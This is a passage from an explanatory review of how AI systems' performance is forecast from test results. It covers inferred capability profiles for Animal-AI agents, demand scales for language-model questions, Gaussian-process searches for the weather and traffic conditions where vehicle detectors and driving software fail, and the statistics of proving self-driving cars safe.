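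Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did best with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as trouble with lava or poor eyesight. It also estimated every capability on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the root-mean-square error of these estimates for all the agents and then for the 13 whose rules used only features in the layout.

| Capability | All 30 agents | 13 agents that fit the layout |
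|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Moving on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Avoiding lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Using platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Using ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Burden and colleagues call these errors modest, but some are larger than that suggests. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if true levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The invented agents were not spread evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but an error of 0.28 for object permanence, the subject of the experiment, is unimpressive. The error of 0.13 for agents that fit the layout is much better. The accuracy of an inferred capability evidently depends a lot on whether the modeler has included the right features.

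The forecasts were better than the explanations. On the 20% of tests that Team B's model had not used, it had better Brier scores for 21 agents than forecasts based on each agent's own average, equal scores for four and worse scores for five. Its mean score over all 30 agents was 0.127, compared with 0.178 for the averages. For the agent that usually failed around lava, it scored 0.067, compared with 0.250. That agent's rule was partly random, so even a forecaster who knew the rule could not have expected to score much better than 0.067.

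The agent's average predicted results better than the layout mostly where conditions made little difference. One such agent passed every test, and another passed 90% of them at random. For a system like Car B, a layout can predict no better than the average.

### When the explanation is wrong

Two of the invented agents were "fraudsters". They had no object permanence and went to the place where they had last seen the reward. This worked in nearly all the tests. It failed only in some of those modeled on experiments with chicks, in which the lights go out and the reward changes direction in the dark, so the last place the agent saw it is the wrong place to go. Only 36 tests of this type required object permanence, compared with 359 of the type with three screens.

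Team B concluded that both fraudsters had object permanence. The estimates were at the top of the scale with small standard deviations, so looking for uncertain estimates, as Burden and colleagues recommend, would have given no warning. The forecasts were also slightly worse than the averages, at 0.026 against 0.007 for one fraudster and 0.077 against 0.064 for the other. The researchers suggest giving the few decisive tests more weight when an agent does well on everything else.

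Testers could misjudge a car in the same way. Suppose it slows down for warning signs and not for the bends themselves. It will pass every test on a signposted bend, and if there are thousands of these passes, a handful of failures on unmarked bends will hardly lower its inferred capability on bends. The testers would then overestimate how well it would drive on a rural road without signs.

A different problem arose with Agent 23 because Team B's layout did not include the type of task. The agent could solve the tests with three screens, which the researchers call cup tasks, but failed the other kinds of object-permanence test. The cup tasks also happened to be the only object-permanence tests without platforms, so Team B concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. Burden and colleagues say this conclusion was not unreasonable.

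Yet the forecasts for agent 23 were excellent, with a Brier score of 0.012, compared with 0.250 for predictions based only on its average success rate. In the held-out tests, as in the others, a platform was a reliable sign of the kind of task the agent failed. If testers had built a cup task with a platform, the same forecast would probably have been wrong, and a developer who tried to fix the agent's supposed trouble with platforms would have wasted time. Good forecasts on more tests of the same kind are therefore weak evidence that the inferred capabilities are real.

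Burden and colleagues argue that their method should predict better than an average when the mix of tests changes. If testers dropped the easy tasks, the old average would be too high, but the link between demands and success would remain. They did not check this experimentally. The argument is sound for agents that fit the layout, but for agent 23 it would depend on whether platforms and task types continued to occur together.

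### Why not use item response theory?

Psychologists have been inferring abilities from test results for decades, and their standard tool, item response theory, looks very similar. It also predicts the chance of success with a logistic curve, and in the simplest version the input is ability minus difficulty. More elaborate versions let the curve's steepness vary between questions, or add a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing.

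Item response theory differs in that it estimates difficulty from the results of other systems. If 50 cars drive 100 roads, a statistician can use the table of successes and failures to estimate the cars' abilities and the roads' difficulties together. Roads that few cars complete get high difficulty scores, and cars that complete those roads get high ability scores. With only one car, the statistician cannot tell a difficult road from an ordinary road that this car handles badly. A road that no car has driven has no difficulty score, so the basic method cannot forecast how a car will do on it.

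In a measurement layout, a road's difficulty is calculated from its features, such as visibility in meters or the radius of its bends. A developer can therefore assess one car alone and forecast how it will perform on a new road after measuring that road. However, someone has to know which features matter. A developer using item response theory would correctly rate a road as difficult even if the cause were something nobody had thought of, like the angle of the evening sun.

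One version in between, the linear logistic test model, calculates a question's difficulty from its demands, so it can be applied to new questions. But it gives each system just one ability, so it could not describe a car that is good in fog and bad on bends. And its parameters still come from the whole population of systems.

Methods that depend on a population of AI systems are awkward to use because the population changes so fast. In the supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues compare two studies that inferred the underlying abilities of language models from the scores of many models. One found three abilities and the other, only months later, found one. They think this is most likely because the studies used different models. They also explain that psychologists rarely build a model from one person's answers alone because other people's results are informative and collecting enough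 data from one person is costly. A single language model, by contrast, can answer 16,000 questions. Collecting that much data from one car is realistic in simulation but not on real roads.

### Demand scales for language models

To build a measurement layout, an expert must identify the demands of every test, which is slow even for a simple arena with ramps and lava. Zhou and colleagues, including Burden, tried to solve this problem for language models in a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, following a preprint with the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

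They wrote 18 scales that apply to any question in text. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". For example, the well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved in her absence may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but at 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate measure records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

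The levels are meant to mean the same thing on every scale. For instance, a question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would almost always include at least one who could answer it, but a group of 100 often would not. The researchers used this as a rule of thumb and did not calibrate it with real groups of people. They describe their scales as independent of any population, which is true of populations of AI systems, but the scales do refer to a human population.

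A language model, GPT-4o, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample and settled their disagreements by discussion. The average agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86 on an index where anything over 0.7 counts as good.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions and estimated 18 abilities for each model. For each scale, they kept only the questions where no other demand was higher than the one on that scale, and fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. The ability is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the curve for natural science used 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3. The model's average on those questions was 62%. If testers added hundreds of copies of the hardest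 ones, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability would remain 4.3.

An ability estimate still depends partly on the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their way of selecting questions depends on which demands tend to occur together in the collection. Because few questions were very hard, they also assumed that models would have no successes at level 20. They added an artificial point there and gave it half the total weight in the fit. The best models have estimated abilities above 5, where there was no data, so those estimates depend heavily on that point.

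The profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities on the reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem has demands of 2 or less on those scales, well below the model's abilities, while a typical hard OlymMATH problem has demands of 4 or even 5, which are close to or above them.

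The scales also showed that many tests are poorly designed for this purpose. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark covered a range of levels on the abilities it was meant to measure, while keeping other demands low. None of the 20 benchmarks did both. Success on MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations, depended more on picking out information from a long text than on calculating. Testers cannot infer how well a system handles bends from roads that are all equally winding, and they will misjudge it if the most winding roads are also the foggiest.

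### Do demand levels improve forecasts?

To make forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, and the only inputs here were the 18 demand levels and the guessing measure. They compared it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model, fine-tuned to predict from the full text of each question whether the tested model would get it right.

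They measured the forecasts' calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed success rates after sorting the forecasts into ten bands, so 0.02 means the forecasts are off by about two percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a question the model got right had a higher forecast than one it got wrong. A forecaster that always gave the model's average success rate would score 0.5 on discrimination, the same as guessing at random.

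| Questions to forecast | Calibration error: demand levels | Calibration error: fine-tuned model | Discrimination: demand levels | Discrimination: fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.037 | 0.121 | 0.747 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the two methods were equally good at telling likely successes from likely failures (discrimination). When the researchers withheld whole tasks, the method based on demand levels scored only 0.022 higher on discrimination, but its calibration error was less than a third of the other method's. Its advantage grew when they withheld whole benchmarks, though both methods got worse.

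This is a harder test than the random holdouts in the Animal-AI studies, and the calibration result is impressive. An operator who refuses any job with less than a 90% chance of success needs jobs forecast at 90% to succeed about 90% of the time. The random forest took about four seconds to train for each model, while the fine-tuned predictor needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

The result for OpenAI's o1, the most capable model in the study, was weaker than the averages. On benchmarks left out of training, discrimination was nearly the same with demand levels (0.710) as with the fine-tuned model (0.704). Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks to gaps in their collection, which lacks some combinations of demands and has very few questions hard enough for the best models. The version of o1 they tested dates from December 2024, and later models will provide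 even fewer failures to train a predictor on. The researchers plan to extend the scales upward.

These forecasts do not use capability levels. The random forest learned directly from past results which demands go with failure, much as Burnell and colleagues' decision tree did with the size and distance of rewards. Zhou and colleagues say that comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can also produce forecasts, but in the preprint they call the trained predictor the better option. Their results are therefore good evidence for measuring demands on general scales, but much weaker evidence that a short list of capability levels can explain a system's performance. They did find that six of the dimensions forecast about as well as the full set, which suggests that the list of demands can be short.

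None of the 18 scales covers navigation or robotics, so a car developer could not use them as they are. Some of the work would be easier for driving, because instruments can measure visibility and bend radius, so a language model does not have to rate them. The developer would still have to find a scale for factors such as how unpredictable other traffic is, and decide whether good performance on one scale can make up for poor performance on another.

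## Fitting a performance surface and choosing the next test

To build a measurement layout, a developer has to decide whether a car's skill on bends makes up for its poor vision in fog, and may not know the answer. For Car A, the wrong decision led to wrong forecasts in three of 16 cells. The developer can instead fit a flexible function, called the performance surface, to the existing results and use it to forecast performance in any mix of conditions. If the function also estimates its own uncertainty, the developer can see which forecasts are least reliable and run the next test where the result would reduce that uncertainty most.

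This approach still requires assumptions, though it doesn't need a theory of capability. Someone has to choose the factors, and the function has to encode an assumption about how similar two conditions must be for a result in one to be evidence about the other.

### How a Gaussian process fills the gaps

The usual choice of function is a *Gaussian process*. It starts from a rough expectation for every condition, and each test result then pulls the estimates for similar conditions toward it. The strength of the pull depends on a formula called the kernel, which turns the distance between two conditions into a correlation. A common version is:

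correlation = *e*^(−distance² / (2 × length²))

The length sets how far from a tested condition a result still changes the estimates. Suppose fog runs from 0 to 1 in nine levels, and a modeler expects a detector to score 0.70 at every level, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.10. The first test, at fog 0.5, gives 0.60. With a length of 0.24, and ignoring measurement noise, the estimates change as follows.

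| Distance from the tested level | Correlation | New estimate | New uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0 |
| One level | 0.87 | 0.613 | 0.049 |
| Two levels | 0.58 | 0.642 | 0.081 |
| Four levels | 0.11 | 0.689 | 0.099 |

The result was 0.10 lower than expected, so each estimate falls by 0.10 times its correlation with the tested condition. The uncertainty halves one level away from the test, but the test has almost no effect four levels away. Well outside the tested range, a Gaussian process returns the modeler's starting guess.

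With several tests, the calculation needs matrices, mainly so that two tests in nearly identical conditions don't count as two independent pieces of evidence:

estimate = *k* (*K* + *ε*²*I*)⁻¹ *Y*

variance = *k*₀ − *k* (*K* + *ε*²*I*)⁻¹ *k*ᵀ

*Y* lists the test results as differences from the starting expectation, and the first formula gives the correction to that expectation. *K* holds the covariances (correlations multiplied by the starting variance) between tested conditions, and *k* holds those between the new condition and each tested one. *k*₀ is the starting variance, *I* is the identity matrix and *ε* is the measurement noise. Because *Y* does not appear in the second formula, the uncertainty depends on which conditions were tested, not on the results. Surprising results will not widen it unless the modeler re-estimates the settings.

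To forecast whether a system will meet a requirement, the modeler subtracts the requirement from the performance estimate and divides by the estimate's uncertainty. The modeler then looks up that ratio in a table of the normal distribution to find the probability that the system will meet the requirement.

Modelers generally fit the surface to measured scores rather than pass/fail results. Scores of 0.66 and 0.90 both pass a requirement of 0.65, but the first is much closer to failure. The method relies on scores changing gradually, so the surface would not show an abrupt drop between two tests.

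### Three vehicle detectors in edited weather

Li and colleagues tested this approach with a method they call ALONSO. Their test produced the detector comparison in which YOLO11s led in clear weather but fell short in fog and darkness. They took 7,481 street photographs from KITTI, a standard driving collection, and used software to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. Each effect had nine levels from 0 to 1. At full strength, their fog formula lets through about 5% of the light from an object 50 meters away. The edited photographs may not closely resemble real weather.

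Varying three effects together gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 settings. Each test runs the detector on every photograph at one setting, so a full grid takes more than five million image runs per detector. The researchers ran all the grids, leaving out only mixtures of rain and falling snow. With the full results known, they could reveal them one at a time to see how quickly each testing strategy found the capability boundary.

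The required F1 was 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached in clear weather. RT-DETR-L scored 0.699 in clear weather, so it could lose only 0.049 before falling short, and it met the requirement at only 489 of the 4,201 settings. Faster R-CNN met it at 2,266 and YOLO11s at 3,007.

### Choosing the next test

A test is most useful where the pass-or-fail forecast is in doubt and the result would also reduce doubt about other settings. ALONSO measures doubt at each untested setting as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast chance of meeting the requirement. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and close to 0 when a pass or fail is nearly certain. ALONSO adds up the doubt over the whole grid, estimates how much each candidate test would remove on average, and picks the test that would remove the most. To save time, it considers at most 16 candidates, made up of the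 eight settings where predicted performance is closest to the requirement relative to its uncertainty and the eight where it is most uncertain.

In one example, Li and colleagues use a grid of 81 combinations of fog and low light for the detector YOLO11s. After seven tests, the surface gave an estimated score of 0.65838 at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875, with an uncertainty of 0.07774. Dividing the estimate's margin over the required 0.65 by its uncertainty gives (0.65838 − 0.65) / 0.07774 = 0.108, which corresponds to a 0.543 chance of meeting the requirement. Testing this setting would remove its own pass-or-fail uncertainty, 0.543 × 0.457 = 0.248, and an expected 1.278 from the rest of the grid. The total of 1.526 was slightly higher than the runner-up's 1.499, so this setting was tested eighth. The detector scored 0.643 and failed, although its estimated chance of passing had been slightly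 above half.

The fifteenth test used the same low-light level with slightly less fog (0.375). Testing the runner-up would have reduced uncertainty more at its own setting (0.190 against 0.146) but less at other settings. The detector scored 0.668, just enough to pass. A straight line between this score and the failing score at higher fog puts the pass/fail boundary at fog 0.465.

Testers also need to know when to stop, and in real use they would not have the true results to check predictions against. ALONSO counts the untested settings whose 90% interval still includes the requirement. Testing ends when that count is at or below 10% of the grid three times in a row.

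### What the chosen tests were worth

Li and colleagues compared ALONSO with nine other ways of choosing tests, all using the same Gaussian process. One, the rule from an earlier boundary search in *HiddenGems* (Petrov, Fang and colleagues, 2022), alternates between testing near the predicted boundary and testing far from earlier tests. Another, expected feasibility, favors settings whose scores are likely to be close to the requirement. A third, a refined grid, starts with widely spaced settings and fills in the gaps regardless of the results.

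The table gives two kinds of result. The first is the number of wrong pass-or-fail forecasts, out of 9,120, at settings between the grid points after a fixed number of tests (64 for three factors). The second is how many of 190 three-factor runs were accurate enough when they stopped, meaning they wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5% of the passing ones.

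| Way of choosing tests | Wrong forecasts out of 9,120 | Runs within the error targets at stopping, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| ALONSO | 23 | 188 |
| Rule of Petrov and colleagues | 26 | 181 |
| Expected feasibility | 43 | 174 |
| Refined grid | 87 | 160 |
| Random | 132 | 44 |

ALONSO stopped after an average of 69 tests instead of 729. Its lead over the 2022 rule is small, and the older rule was very slightly better on the grid points. Most of the benefit evidently comes from aiming tests at the boundary, which both rules do. The researchers had also looked at the off-grid settings during development, so the error counts may be slightly too low.

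The fitted surface accounts for part of the gain. When the researchers chose tests at random and gave each untested setting the verdict of its nearest tested neighbor, 8.82% of the verdicts were wrong. Fitting a Gaussian process to the same tests cut the error rate to 3.31%, and choosing the tests with ALONSO as well cut it to 0.165%.

Stopping early saves more tests when there are more factors. In a matched comparison, it cut the number of tests 1.2-fold with one factor, 4-fold with two and just over 10-fold with three. The saving with one factor is so small that a developer concerned only about fog might as well test all nine levels.

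The two runs that missed the targets both involved Faster R-CNN on grids where it failed at only a few settings, six in one case and 13 in the other. In each case, the surface wrongly predicted a pass at one of them. A stopping rule based on the share of uncertain settings can easily overlook a failure region that small. This is a problem for safety engineers, who need to know about rare failures in otherwise reliable systems.

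### Borrowing a surface from another detector or another street

Sixty-nine tests is still a lot if a developer has to repeat them for every software update and every street, so Li and colleagues tried reusing performance surfaces.

With the refined grid, a detector's own surface gave the wrong verdict on 0.95% of off-grid forecasts, compared with 34.50% for another detector's surface. Much of the difference arose because some detectors score lower everywhere. Using one shared shape, moved up or down to suit each detector, cut the error rate to 12.32% with the same total number of tests and 5.22% with three times as many. The remaining error reflects differences in how the detectors respond to fog compared with darkness, which moving the whole surface up or down cannot correct.

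The requirement also accounts for part of the 34.50%. RT-DETR-L was only 0.049 above it in clear weather, so its surface would predict that the other two detectors fail in many conditions they can handle. With a more lenient requirement, the swap might have looked less bad. Either way, a developer who replaces the detector needs new tests.

For a new photograph from a known drive, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the whole three-factor grid from the clear image, then combined its output with measured results from similar-looking photographs. Without any tests on the new photograph, the combined prediction was correct about whether the detector would pass or fail in 77.76% of weather settings, compared with 66.00% for the drive's average. Four tests on the photograph raised this to 81.95%, but the method still predicted a pass in 16.08% of the settings where the detector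 failed.

A detector's score on a single photograph is hard to predict because each photograph contains so few vehicles. In three consecutive frames of one drive, with light fog and slight darkening, YOLO11s found two, one and then two of four vehicles. Its F1 went from 0.67 to 0.40 and back to 0.67, crossing the requirement twice. The weather settings were the same in all three frames, so no smooth function of weather could reproduce these changes.

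Near-duplicate photographs may also account for much of the 77.76%. When the researchers held out frames at random, most would have had close neighbors from the same few seconds of driving, and copying the most similar photograph's results was wrong for 24.12% of settings. When they held out a continuous stretch of road instead, the error rose to 38.72%, slightly worse than using the drive's average (37.80%). These figures are for simple copying, but they suggest that the full method would also be less successful on a new stretch of the same road. Li and colleagues leave new routes in natural weather as an open question.

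### Searching for boundaries with a whole driving system

Finding the performance boundary of a complete driving system is harder than testing a detector on fixed photographs, because other traffic reacts to the car and each test is a simulated drive. Petrov and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out in front of an automated car and mapped the conditions in which the car avoided a collision, stayed in its lane and kept its acceleration within limits. They needed about a sixth of the simulations that a full sweep would take.

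A year later, Tu, Suo and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto presented a method called GUARD in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They applied it to ten traffic situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or the car merging from an on-ramp, each with five factors. The driving software passed if it stayed at least one meter from everything else.

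GUARD chooses tests with a rule called Straddle:

priority = 0.5 × uncertainty − distance of the estimate from the requirement

If the surface predicts a gap of 1.1 meters in some condition, with an uncertainty of 0.6, that condition's priority is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2. A condition with a predicted gap of 3 meters and an uncertainty of 1 has a priority of −1.5, because the car would probably be safe even if the prediction were far off. This rule is simpler than ALONSO's, which also considers what a test would reveal about other conditions.

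GUARD labels a condition a pass if the chance of passing is at least 70%, a failure if the chance of failing is at least 70%, and unknown otherwise. Under this rule, ALONSO's 0.543 would have counted as unknown.

After 1,000 simulated drives per scenario, GUARD had labeled 94.3% of the conditions and correctly identified 58.9% of the failures. An ordinary grid with four levels per factor found 25.0%, and HiddenGems found 14.8%. Of the conditions GUARD labeled as passes, 5.89% were really failures, compared with 18.9% for the grid and 16.0% for HiddenGems.

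The number of factors probably explains why HiddenGems did so much worse here than in the ALONSO study. HiddenGems makes a prediction for every cell of a grid, so its computing time grows exponentially with the number of factors, and Tu and colleagues could use only six levels per factor. The older methods did well with one or two factors.

GUARD did comparatively well, but it still passed about 30% of the failures to which it gave a definite label. ALONSO wrongly passed only 13 of 4,570 failures in its off-grid forecasts. But GUARD's 1,000 drives cover its space far more thinly, since five factors at ALONSO's resolution would make 59,049 settings. The gap between moving vehicles presumably also varies less smoothly than a score averaged over thousands of photographs, and Tu and colleagues list smoothness among the assumptions they would like to relax.

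GUARD can also compare two versions of driving software without such precise boundaries. The team estimated that their software failed in 18.5% of conditions and a more aggressive version failed in 24.0%. Overlaying the two surfaces let them find conditions where only the aggressive version failed. In one, it changed lanes among merging vehicles and collided.

Tests chosen near a boundary include far more close calls than normal driving does, so their raw pass rate is not a valid estimate of the overall success rate. In a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) used a method that both finds problems and estimates how often they occur. It favored conditions where performance might be low, and found ten times as many problems as random sampling or importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples some conditions and then corrects for it. The variance of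 its frequency estimates was 15 times smaller than with random sampling and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling.

All these searches describe a traffic situation with a handful of numbers. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that which numbers are used changes the simulated outcomes, and that the set in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping might not be the best one. Adding more numbers makes the description more faithful but makes it harder to cover the range of possible situations. The paper suggests also replaying recorded traffic to check whether the simplified description is still fair.

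### Forecasting from the scene itself

A performance surface over fog and road bends requires measurements of both. Other methods work from the car's sensor data instead. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) sorts these methods by whether they examine the detector's input, output or confidence.

Confidence is the easiest measure to obtain and the least trustworthy. Li and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN labeled a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999 in one night scene. A vehicle that the detector misses has no confidence score.

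Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, predicted how well a pedestrian detector would work at each place on a route from its record there on earlier drives. They drove the same roads in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, 60 kilometers in all, and recorded where the detector was right and wrong, using a laser-based detector as the reference. At each place, they started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure and added the real ones, so eight correct detections and two errors gave an estimated success rate of 9/12, or 75%. Before each frame of a new drive, the car offered to drive itself if the detector's past success rate there was likely to be above a chosen threshold, and otherwise handed over to a person. The records showed some very local weaknesses, such as a bike rack that the detector repeatedly mistook for a pedestrian.

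They tried matching past frames by location alone and by appearance as well, so that night drives would count for more at night. With a threshold of 60% and the older of two detectors, the results were:

| Past frames used | Frames driven automatically | Detection errors in those frames |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 7% | about 21% |
| Nearby and similar in appearance | 41% | about 30% |
| Same, with a wrong offer to drive costing three times as much as a wrong refusal | 24% | about 26% |

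The last column is the share of automatically driven frames with at least one missed pedestrian or false alarm, calculated from the published percentages. Over all frames, the share was about 43%, so the records helped, but not enough to make the detector safe to rely on. With the newer detector and a threshold of 70%, the decisions also switched between automatic and manual driving every meter on average, while the paper cites research showing that a driver can take up to 15 seconds to resume control.

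In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how well image-recognition networks would perform in a new city, using only unlabeled images from that city. Their earlier grid of brightness, position and scene type had missed the effect of a change of camera. This time they used the embedding, the list of numbers (4,096 in two of the networks) that a network computes just before its final answer. They used a decision tree to group labeled test images by these numbers and recorded how often the network was right in each group. They then sorted the new images into the same groups and weighted each group's success rate by its share of the new images, as they had done with the grid's cells. They counted any image outside the range of the test images as "unknown".

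For one network deciding whether image patches from JAAD contained a pedestrian, the method forecast 10% failures plus 11% unknown, and the true failure rate was 12%. The paper counts its method as the best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but six of those had no earlier method to compare with, so seven out of nine is a fairer figure. The forecasts were less useful when the images changed a lot. On a set that added night photographs to a daytime task, one network failed 20% of the time, and most of those failures were among the unknowns. A large unknown share is still a reason to test more before using the system.

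Other monitors work from operating conditions while the car is driving. ODCNet (Haowei Xu and colleagues, 2025) learns to forecast failure from those conditions. Li and colleagues describe it as combining active testing with a Gaussian process that corrects the errors of another forecast, and one of its case studies was vehicle detection. Its method is therefore close to ALONSO's, but its purpose is to warn during a drive. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* had earlier proposed learning such a monitor from a sequence of observations, to warn when the system was about to leave the conditions in which it is safe.

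Some monitors look only for unfamiliar scenes. *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* describes monitors that score how unexpected each scene is and raise an alarm above a threshold. These scores don't measure how likely the car is to fail. Car A would fail on a foggy hairpin no matter how many foggy hairpins its developers had recorded, and it might safely pass something unfamiliar, such as a camel, on a clear, straight road.

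*Predictability in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Martí-Pérez, 2025) describes a traffic-sign assessor, under development with the carmaker Renault, that would draw on nearly all these sources. An assessor is a small model that predicts how well another model will do on each case. This one is meant to predict how closely a detector's boxes will match the real signs in a camera frame. Its inputs include location, speed, weather tags, blur, contrast and a compressed description of the scene. They also include the detector's own confidence, which would only be available after the detector runs, although the stated aim is to predict beforehand. The paper is a thesis plan and reports no results. It also proposes demand scales for driving, covering things like occlusion, lighting contrast and weather severity, which would fill the gap that the language-model scales leave.

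### Margins of error that hold on bends

A developer needs to know how far off a forecast might be, whichever method produced it. A Gaussian process estimates its own uncertainty, but the estimate is reliable only if the kernel is well chosen. *Conformal prediction* sets the margin of error by comparing forecasts with results that were not used to fit the model.

Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, used it to predict how far a simulated research car would stray sideways from its planned path. The car had four independently steered wheels, some of which the researchers weakened or disabled. They ran 33,300 simulations, one for each combination of 222 road segments from Braunschweig, Germany, 15 maneuvers and ten states of repair.

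A neural network learned to predict a lower and an upper limit for the car's deviation. Such limits are often too narrow, so the researchers checked them against 4,000 runs that the network had not trained on. They measured how far each result fell outside its limits, or how much room it had inside them, and adjusted the limits so that about 90% of the results fell between them. This method works even if the network predicts poorly, because the limits just end up farther apart, but it requires future runs to resemble the 4,000.

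The guarantee applies to the average, which can hide the same things here as it did for Car A. Intervals that always hold on the easiest 80% of roads could fail half the time on the other 20% and still be right 90% of the time overall. Reuter and colleagues found a milder version of this on 4,000 further runs. The ordinary intervals contained the true deviation 90.8% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time on straighter roads and 84.8% on sharper bends. Misses were nearly three times as likely on the bends, where straying from the path is presumably most dangerous.

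They adjusted the limits separately for the two groups of roads to equalize coverage. The intervals then contained the actual result 90.5% of the time on straighter roads and 90.8% on winding ones. The total number of misses hardly changed, but winding roads no longer accounted for most of them.

A car could use the upper limit on how far it will stray to choose a maneuver. On a lane 3.47 meters wide, a car 1.96 meters wide has about 0.75 meters to spare on each side. With badly damaged steering, a lane change at a sideways acceleration of 4.5 meters per second squared had an upper limit of 0.87 meters, so the car should reject it. At 4.0 meters per second squared, the limit was 0.56 meters, so the maneuver was acceptable. In simulation, the car strayed by 0.35 meters. If no maneuver fits, the car stops in its lane.

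Reuter and colleagues state that their method cannot support claims about conditions unlike those in the data. Even within the data, equal coverage applies only to the groups the developer has chosen. Their "sharper" group starts at a curvature of 0.003 per meter (a radius of about 330 meters) and includes turns with a radius of 25 meters, so the intervals could still be too narrow on the tightest turns. Smaller groups would help, but each one needs its own calibration runs. Splitting ten factors into two levels each would make 1,024 groups, so 4,000 runs would leave about four per group.

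## Limiting claims to tested conditions

Reuter and colleagues' margins of error apply only to roads like those in their data, and some safety engineers would limit every forecast in the same way. They would let a car drive itself only in conditions where its developers have tested it and found it safe enough. These conditions make up the car's operational design domain (ODD). If nobody has tested the car in fog 3 on bend 3, it may not drive itself there, whatever a capability profile or a fitted surface predicts.

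This caution is reasonable even though ALONSO's forecasts of detector scores were rarely wrong. A wrong forecast about a car can kill someone, and the factors a forecaster has measured leave out many dangers on the road.

### Why an accurate forecast may not be enough

If refusing a journey costs an operator $20 and a crash costs $200,000 on average, the operator should refuse any journey with a crash risk above 1 in 10,000. The best forecasts in Zhou and colleagues' study of language models were off by about one percentage point on average, even on familiar tasks. That error is a hundred times the highest risk this operator should accept. A forecaster might do better with cars, but would need a very large number of journeys to prove it.

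Forecasters also have to know what to measure. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list what developers of self-driving cars should consider under four headings: operating conditions, objects and events, the car's own maneuvers, and faults. Their lists include glare, bouncing drink cans, funeral processions and smashed insects on a sensor. For every combination across the four headings, developers must either make sure the car can handle it or exclude it from the conditions the car is designed for. Koopman and Fratrik call their lists "almost certainly incomplete" and warn that some combinations may be dangerous even if the car can handle each factor separately.

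Unlikely combinations of conditions still matter because a large fleet will meet them. If a fleet makes a million journeys a week, something that happens once in a million journeys will happen about once a week.

Some real incidents would have been hard to list in advance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following a bus with a hinge in the middle. It tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Another robotaxi got stuck in wet concrete, and a group of robotaxis stopped when a concert overloaded the nearby phone network. A performance surface over fog and bends could not have predicted any of these incidents.

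Ordinary test driving has an advantage here, because a car on public roads encounters hinged buses whether or not anyone has listed them. If the test journeys are a fair sample of future ones, the failure rate in testing includes the effect of every factor, recorded or not.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a car completes *n* journeys without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

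(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 journeys without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 journeys without a failure. The journeys must also be independent, so 30,000 laps of the same simulated road would be much weaker evidence.

Testing each cell of a performance grid separately therefore takes a very large number of journeys. At 30,000 journeys per cell, a 16-cell grid of fog and bends needs 480,000, and a grid of five factors with four grades each needs more than 30 million. Each bound still has its own 5% chance of error. For 95% confidence in all 16 cells at once, the testers would need nearly twice as many journeys, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 5.8.

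Pooling the cells requires far fewer journeys than testing each one separately, but it can hide a high failure rate in a rare cell. For example, 30,000 journeys without a failure would bound the car's average failure rate at 1 in 10,000. But if only 1% of those journeys were on foggy hairpins, the car would have driven 300 there, and its failure rate in that cell could be 1%.

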